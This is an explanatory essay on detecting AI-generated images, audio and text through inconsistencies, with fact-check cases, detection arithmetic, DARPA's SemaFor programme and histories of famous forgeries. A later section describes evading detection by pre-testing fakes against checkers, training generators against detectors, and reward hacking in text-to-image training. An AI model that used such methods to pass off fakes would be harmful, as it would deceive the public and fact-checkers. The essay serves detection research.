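# Can inconsistencies and factual errors still expose AI-made media?

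## Inconsistencies as evidence of a fake

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text made wholly or largely by an AI model, usually called a generator. People have often identified synthetic media by mistakes such as a hand with six fingers or a building in the wrong city. Whether this keeps working as generators improve depends on which mistakes disappear and how often genuine photographs seem to contain such mistakes too.

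In September 2025 a picture of an enormous crowd waving Union Jacks along a tree-lined road spread as a photograph of the Unite the Kingdom rally in London. One Facebook post with the picture drew 130,000 reactions, and Elon Musk reposted it on X. Several Indian news outlets ran it in their coverage, according to Annie Lab's *This image used in news reports on London protest likely AI-generated* (2025). The road looked like the Mall, which passes under Admiralty Arch, but the arch in the picture was the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. In *Image Of British Union Jack Flags Crowding The Mall In London*, Duke (2025) confirmed the match with a reverse image search. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact noted in *Image of crowd waving Union Jacks isn't from recent London protest* that many of the flags also merged with each other and with the people holding them.

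The arch alone shows only that the picture is not of London, since the Champs-Élysées in Paris is a real tree-lined avenue that ends at the Arc de Triomphe. A genuine photograph of Paris with a false caption would contain the same error. The flags are evidence that the picture is not a photograph at all, because real cloth does not fuse with a person's arm. Despite both faults, Full Fact concluded only that the picture was "almost certainly" AI-made, and explained that it often cannot rule out editing or some other digital method.

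An inconsistency tell is a contradiction that counts as evidence of a fake. The melted flags are an internal inconsistency because parts of the picture clash with each other, or with what everybody knows about cloth and bodies. The arch is an external inconsistency because the picture clashes with a fact from elsewhere, here what stands at the end of the Mall. Covering the caption is a quick way to tell the two kinds apart, since a six-fingered hand is still wrong without it, while the arch is wrong only if somebody claims that the road is in London.

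This matters for any forecast because a generator can eliminate internal errors by getting better at producing coherent scenes in general. To avoid external errors, its output has to match many facts about a particular street on a particular day. However, whoever writes the caption can easily avoid an external contradiction by making a vaguer claim or one that happens to fit.

### Kinds of error

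The best-known inconsistencies are errors of anatomy and function. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) shows hands with extra or merged fingers, a stethoscope whose two earpieces have merged, and a pole that holds nothing up. It sorts internal faults like these into five groups: anatomical, stylistic, functional, physical and sociocultural. The experiment in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) is based on the same scheme.

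Physics and geometry offer stricter tests because a checker can apply them with a ruler. Parallel lines, such as the rails of a railway track, meet at a single point in a photograph, so the roofline and window rows on one wall of a building should also meet at one point when extended. Similarly, lines drawn from the tip of each shadow through the top of the object that casts it should all meet at one point, fixed by the position of the light. If they do not, the shadows are inconsistent with a single light source. Other violations are visible without drawing lines. *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (Tan, Ming and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man with two large pipes resting on his shoulder, with no hand holding them, his jacket uncreased and his posture unchanged by the weight.

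Finding errors of place requires checking an image against facts about its supposed location. After Eid al-Fitr in 2026, an X user posted an image of Muslims at prayer blocking what the user called a highway in Abuja, the Nigerian capital. In *Photo of Muslims worshipping on Abuja road, AI-generated* (2026), the Nigerian fact-checkers at DUBAWA noted that the traffic kept to the left, although Nigerians drive on the right. This contradiction depended on the caption, and would have disappeared if the user had written "Nairobi", where drivers keep left. Some fakes contain both internal errors and errors of place. Full Fact's *Video of Muslims praying in Tube carriage is fake* lists men with the wrong number of fingers, an internal error, and a carriage with both red and yellow poles, a mixture that Full Fact could not find on any London Underground train.

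Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, built a test entirely out of external errors. They took 4,406 news claims, each with its real photograph, and had an image generator change one detail per photograph so that it clashed with the claim. The details fell into nine types: clothing, flags, gestures, signage, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and environment. When the team withheld the claim from the AI model that they had trained to spot the changes, its verdicts got worse, as one would expect if the error lies between the picture and the claim. (DARPA, the US military's research agency, had earlier funded work on machine checks of this general sort under the name semantic forensics.)

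External checks are only as reliable as the records they use. Combs (2026), in *Google Earth AI controversy*, reported that the online-research specialist Henk van Ess had used a new AI feature of Google Earth to add a nonexistent nuclear reactor to a satellite image. A reactor is physically possible, so only a separate record of the site could expose the addition. Satellite images are themselves a standard reference for geolocation, the practice of working out where a camera stood by matching details in a picture to maps and other photographs.

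Something that did not exist at the claimed time, or the wrong season, can expose an image or video as a fake. Van Ess's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes a video that purported to show an Israeli missile strike on Evin Prison in Iran. The footage was supposedly from summer, but the shrubs had no leaves. Somebody had generated it from a photograph taken in 2023. Upload dates help too. Annie Lab traced the Union Jack picture to a post from 31 August, two weeks before the rally it was supposed to show.

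An external contradiction can show that a claim is false, but it does not by itself establish that AI was involved, because genuine footage can carry a false caption. *Footage used to depict Abuja road network traced to Canada* describes a case in which X users shared footage of an impressive road network as Abuja. DUBAWA searched for one of its frames and found a matching photograph from Mississauga in Canada. This is miscaptioned media, genuine material with a false place, date or story, and an external check catches it just as it catches a synthetic fake. Such checks are useful to newsrooms, which mostly want to know whether the claim is true. Sound can also clash with its supposed setting, and GIJN tells reporters to listen for expected background noise that is missing.

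False facts in text, whether inside a picture or in prose, can also expose a fake. Van Ess once challenged people to say, without using a detector, why a picture of a courier's office was not real. According to Creative Bloq, a television box on the counter was labelled both 50 inches and 144 cm, but 50 inches is 127 cm. The customer also seemed to have a third leg. In prose, the equivalent is hallucination, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. People also state false facts confidently, so a false fact is weaker evidence that a machine wrote a text than a melted flag is that a machine made a picture.

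### The rival methods

One of three alternatives to checking for contradictions is to look for statistical traces, patterns in pixels or word choice that generation leaves behind whatever the content shows. Trained detectors can therefore work on an image with no visible mistake, but they can also miss an absurd one. In an example from *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), three detectors failed on a clean AI image of the pope with a rainbow flag. Vision-language models, which can reason in words about what a picture shows, classed it correctly, possibly because the scene was so unlikely. That would be a risky reason, because real news often shows unlikely scenes. Fact-checkers differ on how far to trust detectors. DUBAWA backed its Abuja verdict with two of them, while Full Fact reports in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that it has not found them reliable and does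 not routinely use them.

A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator puts into its output and that a matching detector can read. Images from Google's Gemini contain one called SynthID, which the Gemini app can detect (Euronews, 2026). Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) reports both a SynthID watermark and several visual glitches in the same fake. Inconsistencies and watermarks can also show different things about an image. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that a crowd picture shared as a London march of 16 May 2026 had been online since February and contained SynthID. The earlier date showed that the caption was false, and the watermark showed that Google's tools had made or edited the image.

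A provenance record is signed information about an item's origin and edits. The main standard is C2PA, which users see under the name Content Credentials. A provenance record can help show that a photograph is genuine, whereas a watermark or a visual error such as a melted flag can only help show that an image is fake.

### What makes a tell dependable

A tell is dependable if it appears in a good share of fakes and seldom in genuine items, and if this stays true as generators change. A check's hit rate is the share of fakes it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items it flags. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag should shift belief towards "fake". If the ratio is 1, a flag should not shift belief at all.

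Take an invented check that flags 60% of fakes and 5% of genuine items, so that its ratio is 12. Suppose that a checker starts with a 20% belief that an item is fake. Out of a thousand such items, 200 are fake and 800 genuine. The check flags 120 of the fakes and 40 of the genuine items, so 120 of the 160 flagged items are fake, and belief should rise to 75%. Odds give the same answer faster:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

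A 20% belief is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 12 gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

Now suppose that better generators cut the hit rate to 10%. The check flags only 20 of the 200 fakes and still flags 40 genuine items. The ratio drops to 2, and the belief that a flagged item is fake rises only to 33%, so a flagged item is now more likely to be genuine than fake.

The chance that a flagged item is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the items checked. If only 1% are fake, that chance is no more than 11% even with the original check, because false alarms from the other 99% far outnumber the correct detections. Fact-checkers usually examine items that already look doubtful, so their flags are much more likely to be correct. A newsroom that ran the same check on every incoming photograph would mostly flag real ones.

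The table adds two more invented checks, again starting from a 20% belief.

| Invented check | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a flag | Belief after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% | 10% |
| Fakes stop making the error | 10% | 5% | 2 | 33% | 19% |
| Genuine items appear to make it more often | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| Rare error that genuine items almost never show | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 96% | 18% |

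A tell can fail in two ways. The first is that fakes stop making the error, as has largely happened with hands and lettering. Van Ess writes in GIJN's guide that protest signs in AI images used to carry slogans like "STTPO THE MADNESSS", while some newer models spell perfectly. AI Forensics' *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, from March 2026, warns that parts of it will be out of date within months. The last column of the table shows why it is dangerous to keep using an old test. Van Ess watched an experienced fact-checker declare an AI image authentic because the hand had five fingers, but once generators draw hands properly, a normal hand is almost no evidence that an image is real.

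Detection rates also vary with the type of picture. Kamali and colleagues note that errors have more places to show in a candid group picture than in a portrait with a blurred background, and that low resolution hides errors in both.

The method also fails when genuine media appear to contain errors. Kamali and colleagues reproduce a real 2008 photograph of Joe Biden eating ice cream in which his eyes look black and hollow only because of the resolution. People can also see errors in an image with no flaws because they have been told it is fake. Fortune (2026) describes how people online harshly criticised a real Monet painting after somebody labelled it AI-made. Checks against outside information can mislead too, when the checker lacks the relevant fact. In a March 2022 photograph, the blue tape around a Ukrainian serviceman's arm may look like a generator's error, but Kamali and colleagues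 explain that Ukrainian forces wore it to distinguish themselves from Russian troops.

Still, some errors hardly ever occur in genuine items, as in the last row of the table. No real photograph of the Mall shows the Arc de Triomphe at the end of it, so false alarms come only from checkers who misidentify the arch. Such an error can become rare and still be nearly conclusive evidence against the caption when it appears. But at a hit rate of 10%, the check misses nine fakes in ten, so passing it barely changes how likely an item is to be fake.

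## Whether one error is enough

A rare but conclusive error exposes few fakes on its own, so a defender might look for many kinds of error and hope that every fake contains at least one. DARPA built its Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme, announced in 2019 and launched in 2020, on this idea. Defense One's *The semantics of disinformation* (2019) quoted the agency's argument that makers of fakes would have "to get every semantic detail correct", while defenders would "only need to find one, or a very few, inconsistencies".

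DARPA used "semantic" to mean what an item shows or says. Its *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) lists words, signs, things seen and heard, the relations between them, and their relations to the real world. The alternative was to look for statistical traces such as sensor noise. A skilled forger can mask these fairly easily, for example by filtering a whole image to hide its noise pattern, but no filter will make a street sign match the town in the caption. DARPA's programme page, *SemaFor*, gives mismatched earrings on generated faces as an example of a semantic error.

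The case gets stronger when an item has several parts. In a presentation to bidders, *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019), programme manager Matt Turek worked through an invented news report. The text described a violent crowd outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day, protesting against cuts in Social Security. In the accompanying audio, a speaker welcomed everybody on "this beautiful spring day" and people cheered. The named reporter covered technology, not social events. To repair this fake, a forger would have to change the weather, the mood and the byline without creating a new inconsistency.

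### What the programme built

DARPA (2021) chose four teams to write the software, led by the company Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley. Their programs had to detect fakes and judge whether an item came from its stated source and whether somebody had faked it with malicious intent. Lockheed Martin led the team that would combine the results in a prototype. Turek explained the choice of target by saying that getting every element of a story to line up was "a very tall order" for automated generators, though he qualified this with "currently".

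In the 2019 plan, Turek asked for a system that merged the scores of many detectors into one, rather than relying on a single error. The targets were a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in the first phase, improving to 90% and 5% in the last, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 8 and 18. He also asked bidders to allow for spurious inconsistencies, which arise when the software misreads one part of an item. For instance, if a speech recogniser transcribes "sunny" as "rainy", a truthful report will seem to contradict its own audio.

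The programme ended in September 2024. Together with an earlier DARPA programme, Media Forensics, it had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods" by that March, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). DARPA put some of them in a free public catalogue, which held nearly two dozen tools when Notebookcheck reported on it. It also started a public contest, AI FORCE, for programs that separate authentic images from fully synthetic ones. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, took over the contest under an agreement that DARPA announced in *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Aptima, a contractor that tested the programme's tools, took on the job of finding commercial uses for them.

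Neither DARPA announcement gives hit rates or false-alarm rates, so neither shows whether the teams met the 2019 targets. AI FORCE also accepts any machine-learning method, so an entry can win on statistical traces without finding a contradiction. The programme therefore produced many tools but little public evidence for or against its founding argument, which arithmetic can test more directly.

### Twenty checks at once

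Suppose a newsroom runs 20 checks on every item, on details such as shadows, hands, lettering, flags and weather. Each check wrongly flags 5% of genuine items, and the results are independent of one another. A genuine item passes any one check with probability 0.95, so it passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The other 64% or so fail at least one check.

If fakes err on each check 20% of the time, the 20 checks together catch 99% of them, but they also flag 64% of genuine items. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, compared with 4 for a flag from a single check used alone. If better generators cut the error rate to 8% per check, the newsroom still catches 81% of fakes, but the ratio falls to about 1.3. A checker who initially thought an item had a 20% chance of being fake should then raise that to only 24% after finding an error.

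The newsroom can do better by changing the rule or the checks. The table shows both changes, with 20 independent checks in every row.

| False alarms per check | Errors per check in fakes | Errors needed for a flag | Genuine items flagged | Fakes flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1 | 64% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 8% | 1 | 64% | 81% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 20% | 3 | 7.5% | 79% | 10.5 |
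| 5% | 8% | 3 | 7.5% | 21% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 1 | 2% | 81% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1 | 2% | 33% | 17 |

Waiting for three errors works well when fakes contain many, but it is much less useful against better generators, because most of their fakes contain fewer than three. DARPA's argument still holds for a set of checks that almost never flag genuine items, as in the last two rows. One such check looks for a proven contradiction with a map, such as the Arc de Triomphe on the Mall. With these checks, one error is enough, even if each kind of error appears in only one fake in fifty.

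However, one unreliable check can greatly weaken the whole set. If the newsroom adds a twenty-first check with a 5% false-alarm rate to the set in the fifth row, the share of genuine items flagged rises from 2% to 7%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 41 to 12. For 20 independent checks to have a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, each can wrongly flag only about one genuine item in 400. Few judgements about odd-looking hands or strange lighting are likely to be that reliable.

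These figures assume that errors occur independently, but errors in fakes tend to cluster by generator. Suppose half of all fakes come from an old generator whose output fails each check 40% of the time, and half from a new one whose output never fails. The average error rate is still 20%, but the 20 checks catch only half of the fakes instead of 99%. In genuine items, errors cluster by quality, because a blurred photograph can make hands, lettering and shadows all look wrong. This leaves more genuine items with no errors, but those that do fail may fail three or four checks together, which undermines the rule of waiting for three errors.

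Tests of trained detectors show how large this effect can be, although these detectors look for statistical traces instead of contradictions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. All seven agreed in flagging 18 of the essays, whereas detectors with the same average and independent errors would have agreed on about three at most. Those 18 essays had unusually predictable wording, which several of the detectors relied on to identify AI text.

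Something similar may happen with images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) compared 24 detector set-ups on 600 AI images and 638 real ones. Flagging an image when any one of several detectors flagged it caught more fakes but raised more false alarms. Of the AI images, 37% got past at least 18 of the 24 set-ups. If the detectors' errors were independent, each would have to miss about 70% of fakes to produce that result. Either the detectors were that poor or they tended to miss the same images, and in both cases adding more detectors would help less than the simple arithmetic suggests.

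### A limit on every detector

Combining checks more cleverly can help, but only up to a point. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) established this for AI text by proving a limit that holds for any two sources of items, including cameras and image generators. The limit relates a detector's AUROC to the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources.

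AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items. A detector gives each item a suspicion score, and its user flags everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

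Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the generator and the genuine source are. It is half the sum, over all possible items, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing each item. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item.

Suppose the hands in every picture look normal, are hidden or look distorted. The shares are 50%, 30% and 20% among real photographs, and 30%, 30% and 40% among generated pictures. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so TV is half of 40 points, or 0.2. The best rule is to flag distorted hands, which gives a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The gap between these rates is also 0.2, and no rule can produce a gap larger than TV.

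The limit follows from that last fact. Since the hit rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV, the curve has a ceiling, and the area under the ceiling is the largest possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2 this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even a perfect analyst with unlimited computing power would rank the fake above the genuine item no more than 68% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues also calculate that a detector can catch 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine items only if TV is at least 0.89.

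The limit can serve as a forecast only if we assume that TV shrinks as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it did in a toy language and across four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but they could estimate it for GPT-2 only after reducing the vocabulary to five categories. They conceded that a precise test is very hard. Schnell adds that neither human nor AI writing has a single distribution, since a schoolchild and a lawyer write differently and a model's output changes with its instructions. TV is therefore large for some pairs of human and AI writing and small for others.

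A low TV limits how many fakes a detector can catch, but has much less effect on how convincing each catch can be. A generator that makes perfect pictures 80% of the time and puts an impossible building in the rest has a TV of 0.2. A checker who looks for the building would catch only a fifth of its fakes, but would never flag a genuine photograph as fake.

The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated media depends on what the checker gets to see, which matters for external checks. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) proves a related result only for "text-only, one-shot" detectors, which judge one text with no other information. Schnell argues that additional evidence changes the experiment and can never make the best possible detector worse. For example, a flawless generated image of a crowd in front of the Arc de Triomphe may be impossible to tell from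 a photograph by its pixels, but if the caption places the scene in London, anyone with a map can refute the caption.

### Many items from one source

Another way to get more evidence is to collect more items. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to the pessimistic reading of the limit with the example of a social media account, which can be judged on many posts. If all its posts come from the same source, the TV between a set of machine posts and a set of human posts grows towards 1 as the sets get larger, provided the TV for a single post is above zero, however small.

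A picture with distorted hands has a likelihood ratio of 2, because generated pictures show them twice as often as real ones do. A picture with hidden hands has a ratio of 1, and one with normal hands 0.6. An account that posts 20 generated pictures will typically show eight with distorted hands, six with hidden hands and six with normal hands. Multiplying the 20 ratios gives 2⁸ × 0.6⁶, or about 12. Together the pictures justify a strong suspicion of the account, although no single picture could justify more than a mild one.

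Detection requires many more samples as generators improve. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, so halving TV means collecting about four times as many. Their second theorem shows that even more are needed when the samples depend on each other, such as sentences on the same topic. In one experiment, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 73% on single texts and 97% on pairs. Combining two equally informative scores would normally raise 73% to only about 81%, so the pairs probably helped the classifier in some other way too. Running the machine's text through a paraphrasing program cut detection by about 15%, although longer texts still helped.

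The two results are compatible, as Schnell also points out. The limit matters most for a single picture from an unknown account. A propaganda campaign with hundreds of posts is much easier to expose, and the later phases of DARPA's plan moved from single articles to collections of articles about the same event. Linked items can also contradict each other. Ten pictures of one event form 45 pairs, and the clothes, weather and buildings have to match in every pair.

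A forger can avoid this by posting less. The reply works only if the items in a set are either all fake or all genuine, but an account could contain one invented picture among many real holiday photographs. The real pictures would make the account look trustworthy.

### Checkers that help the forger

DARPA's argument that a forger must get every detail right assumes a single attempt, but generating another image costs very little. Suppose the forger has the same 20 checks as the newsroom and runs them before posting anything, much as older forgers learned from published tests. If a fake has a 20% chance of failing each check, about 1 in 87 passes them all, so the forger makes 87 images on average and posts only the one that passes. If the chance is 8%, the average is about five.

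Developers can also build the checks into the generator's training. The faces with mismatched earrings already came from generators trained this way, called generative adversarial networks, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real pictures. *RealGen* (2025) applies this idea to newer generators, using a fake-image detector as the reward so that the system learns to make pictures the detector classifies as real. It also trains a language model to rewrite the user's request in more detail, with the detector scoring the resulting picture.

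Other systems repair a picture after generating it. *GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to describe the faults in a generated image, fix them, inspect the result and repeat until it finds nothing wrong. In a test on images with known faults, twenty volunteers judged 50 of the corrected images and still found faults of structure, physics or distortion at an average rate of 16% per category, compared with 25% for Google's Nano Banana Pro image editor. Learning to repair images also raised the model's detection accuracy from 96.4% to 98.8%, which is awkward for defenders because finding faults and removing them are closely related skills.

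Training against a checker removes only the errors that the checker detects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined the scoring models that developers commonly use as rewards, which rate beauty, human preference and fit with the request. It found that these models are all poor at detecting structural faults, which the trained generators kept producing. A defender whose checks differ from those used in training may therefore keep an advantage for a while. Publishing the checks tends to end that advantage, unless the error is hard to remove. DARPA seems to have foreseen this, since its 2019 answers to bidders expressed particular interest in inconsistencies that an adversary would need much more data or computing power to overcome.

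Avoiding errors about the outside world takes facts as well as skill. Getting better at anatomy will not help a generator put the right arch at the end of the Mall, but a web search will. An AI system with access to maps, weather reports and news archives can look up the arch, which side of the road people drive on and whether it rained that day before it draws anything. It can also look up the names and dates in a written report. A forger can therefore consult the same records as a checker before the checker does.

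### A record that keeps growing

A forger cannot check a fake against records that do not exist yet. Someone who invents an event on Monday can make it agree with everything published by then, but by Friday the record may also contain other people's videos, a satellite image, police statements, traffic data and a shopkeeper's account of a quiet afternoon. A real event agrees with these new records because it produced them, while an invented one agrees only by luck or because the forger chose details that nobody would record. Better generators do not change this, which is the best reason to expect that external checks will outlast internal ones.

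Missing records can also be evidence of a fake, but how strong that evidence is depends on the place. Suppose that 95% of real mass rallies in central London appear in a stranger's footage within a day, and that 2% of invented rallies seem to, because somebody posts another fake or a mislabelled clip. The absence of such footage then has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of a fake. On a remote road, where perhaps 10% of real accidents appear in anyone else's footage, the ratio is only about 1.1. A checker who treated missing footage as suspicious there would mostly accuse honest witnesses.

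More records also mean more chances of a false contradiction. Camera clocks can be wrong, witnesses misremember, and people can add fakes to the record, as with the nonexistent reactor on the satellite image. A checker who compares a genuine photograph with hundreds of records will probably find one that conflicts with it, the same problem as with the 20 checks. More records help only if the checker confirms that a conflicting record is accurate.

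The argument is also weaker for fake pictures of real events. Later footage confirmed that the London rally of September 2025 took place, so it could have exposed a generated picture with the correct arch only if the picture differed from it in some smaller detail. For a private conversation, further evidence may never appear. If somebody fakes a recording of two politicians talking alone in a car, there may be no other footage, witness or map to contradict it, and the only external evidence may be a log of where the car was.

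## What exposed historical forgeries, and how long it took

People have forged documents and paintings for more than two thousand years, while the record available for checking them has grown, so the history of forgery is the best long-run evidence on how long a fake can go undetected despite its mistakes. Like a generated picture, a forged object can contradict itself or the known facts. Its material can also expose it, for instance when the ink contains a pigment that nobody made at the supposed date, and so can its provenance, the account of who owned it and how it came to light.

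### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a Latin document in which the Roman emperor Constantine gives the popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces. A forger wrote it in the eighth century, long after Constantine's reign in the early fourth. Christopher Coleman, in the introduction to his 1922 translation of Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, thought the Donation was most probably written under Pope Paul I (757–767), because many of its words and phrases are typical of papal letters from those years. At least ten popes cited it, and almost nobody questioned it between the ninth century and the fifteenth.

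In 1440, the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. He had a motive, since he was secretary to a king who was fighting the pope over territory in Italy, but he argued from evidence. The document ranks "satraps" above the Roman Senate, and Valla had never read of a Roman satrap. It describes the emperor's diadem as gold and gems, but a real diadem was a band of cloth. It makes all the Roman clergy consuls, although Rome had only two consuls at a time. Readers can spot these anachronisms only if they know how fourth-century Romans wrote and governed.

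One contradiction takes much less learning to spot. Near the end, Constantine announces that he will build a city named after himself at Byzantium, but in an earlier clause he lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, as if it already had a name and a bishop. Valla replied with the proverb that liars need good memories.

The Tertullian Project's *The Donation of Constantine and the critique of Lorenzo Valla* reviews Valla's arguments one at a time and finds the core still sound. The Donation uses the word "satrap", which came into use for high officials at Rome only in the middle of the eighth century, and mints went on striking Latin coins for Constantine after he had supposedly given up the West. Other arguments were weak, such as the claim that neither Constantine nor the pope would have agreed to the deal. Valla also wrongly argued that Constantine had made his gifts to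 an earlier pope, relying on another forged document. He worked from a shortened copy in a medieval law collection, which lacked some of the eighth-century words that show the full text is a forgery.

The Donation of Constantine contained all its mistakes from the start, but readers lacked the knowledge to see them because few could compare it with genuine Roman documents before the Renaissance. The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa made some of the same arguments about seven years before Valla, and Coleman thought Nicholas made them better. Valla's proof then spread slowly, and nobody printed his treatise until 1517, 77 years after he wrote it.

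Critics used anachronisms to question texts long before Valla. In the fourth century BC the Greek historian Theopompus questioned a stone inscribed with a peace treaty between Athens and Persia from about a hundred years earlier. It was written in the Ionian alphabet, which Athenians did not use until the end of the fifth century, as Godfrey (2009) explains in *Forgery in the ancient world*. About five centuries after Theopompus, the physician Galen judged part of a work ascribed to Hippocrates a forgery because it contained technical terms that early Greek doctors never used. Theopompus may have been wrong about the treaty. Historians still disagree about whether Athens made that peace, and a mason who recut a genuine treaty in the fourth century would have used the newer letters.

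### Paper, paint and ink

From 1887 until about 1906, the English book collector Thomas J. Wise and his partner Harry Buxton Forman produced about a hundred fraudulent pamphlets, which they passed off as rare early printings of nineteenth-century writers. John Carter and Graham Pollard exposed them in 1934. Chemical analysis showed that the paper was younger than the dates printed on it, and the shape of the letter f was also too modern. According to *Well done you forgers* in the London Review of Books, alert London booksellers had long known that something was wrong with the pamphlets and avoided them. This did not protect Wise's best customer, a Chicago banker who bought from him until 1911.

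The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren made his forgeries to pass laboratory tests. One standard test was to dab a painting with alcohol, which softens young oil paint. According to CODART, a network of museum curators, he painted *The Supper at Emmaus*, his most famous "Vermeer", on a real seventeenth-century canvas, with historical pigments bound in Bakelite, an early plastic that hardens when heated. He baked the picture, rolled it to crack the surface and filled the cracks with black ink. It then passed the usual chemical and X-ray checks. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Vermeer, declared it a masterpiece, and the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam bought it for 520,000 guilders.

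Few colleagues contradicted Bredius, whose nickname was "the Pope". Essential Vermeer's *Van Meegeren* calls the forgery heavy-handed and awkward to modern eyes. Van Meegeren and his judges shared the tastes of the 1930s, so the painting's 1930s features looked natural to them. He also painted to fit their theories. Experts suspected that Vermeer had studied in Italy, so Van Meegeren took his composition from the Italian painter Caravaggio.

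Han van Meegeren's own confession, rather than a mistake in the painting, exposed him as a forger. In May 1945 Allied soldiers found another of his fake Vermeers in the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring and traced the sale to van Meegeren. He faced a possible death sentence for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and confessed that he had painted it. Many people did not believe him until he painted one more under the court's supervision, according to Essential Vermeer's *Erroneously attributed Vermeers*. The chemist Paul Coremans found twentieth-century resins in the paint only after that. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The men at Emmaus* also credits the unmasking to the confession.

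A few experts went on defending the *Emmaus* as a real Vermeer. In 1968 the American chemist Bernard Keisch tested it by a method that did not exist when Van Meegeren was alive. White lead, the usual white pigment, contains traces of radioactive lead-210 and radium-226. In lead ore the two give off radiation at equal rates, because decaying radium keeps replacing the lead-210. Smelting removes most of the radium and leaves the lead-210, so fresh pigment has a large surplus of lead-210, which halves every 22 years. After 300 years the surplus is practically gone. Keisch measured about 8.5 decays per minute per gram of lead from the lead-210 in the *Emmaus*, and 0.8 from the radium, a surplus of 7.7. If the paint were 300 years old, the original surplus would have been

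7.7 × 2^(300/22) ≈ 98,000 decays per minute per gram,

far more than any plausible ore could have supplied. The paint was modern.

Material tests do not always settle a dispute so cleanly. The Vinland Map, which surfaced in 1957, labels land south-west of Greenland as Vinland, the Norse name for part of North America. Yale University presented it in 1965 as a fifteenth-century map drawn before Columbus sailed. Specialists in medieval documents were suspicious as soon as they saw photographs. In 1974 the chemist Walter McCrone reported that the ink contained a form of titanium dioxide first sold around 1920. A Californian team then found only traces of titanium and disputed his conclusion, and the argument continued for decades. The parchment did date from the fifteenth century, but Yale's own specialists declared the map a forgery in 2018.

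Some early tests were unreliable. In the late sixteenth century, people in Granada found lead tablets with Arabic writing that gave the city a Christian past reaching back to the time of Jesus. The tablets were recent, but the plumbers, brass workers and silversmiths who examined the lead judged it as old as Roman remains, or older (Dunne, *The House of Forgery*, 2021).

### Mistakes copied from a source

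Forgers often take facts from books and may copy the books' errors. These copied errors are among the strongest evidence of forgery, because a genuine medieval manuscript, for example, cannot contain a misprint that an editor made in 1860.

Konrad Kujau forged the sixty volumes of the Hitler Diaries between 1981 and 1983, and the German magazine *Stern* paid 9.3 million marks for them. He took much of the content from Max Domarus's 1960s edition of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, and copied its errors of fact and date. To protect its scoop, *Stern* let few outsiders see the volumes before it announced them on 25 April 1983. Handwriting experts had judged them genuine, but some of their comparison samples were also by Kujau. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had vouched for the diaries too, but he expressed doubts at the press conference announcing them. Eleven days later, on 6 May, the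 German Federal Archives announced that the paper contained a whitener that came into use only after the war.

The Gospel of Jesus's Wife is a scrap of papyrus written in Coptic, the language of early Christian Egypt, that includes the words "Jesus said to them, 'my wife...'". Karen King of Harvard Divinity School presented it in September 2012. Within weeks, the New Testament scholar Francis Watson argued that somebody had pieced the text together from phrases in the Gospel of Thomas, a known Coptic work. Andrew Bernhard then noticed that the scrap was missing a letter that Coptic grammar requires, and that an online edition of Thomas had accidentally left out the same letter at the same point.

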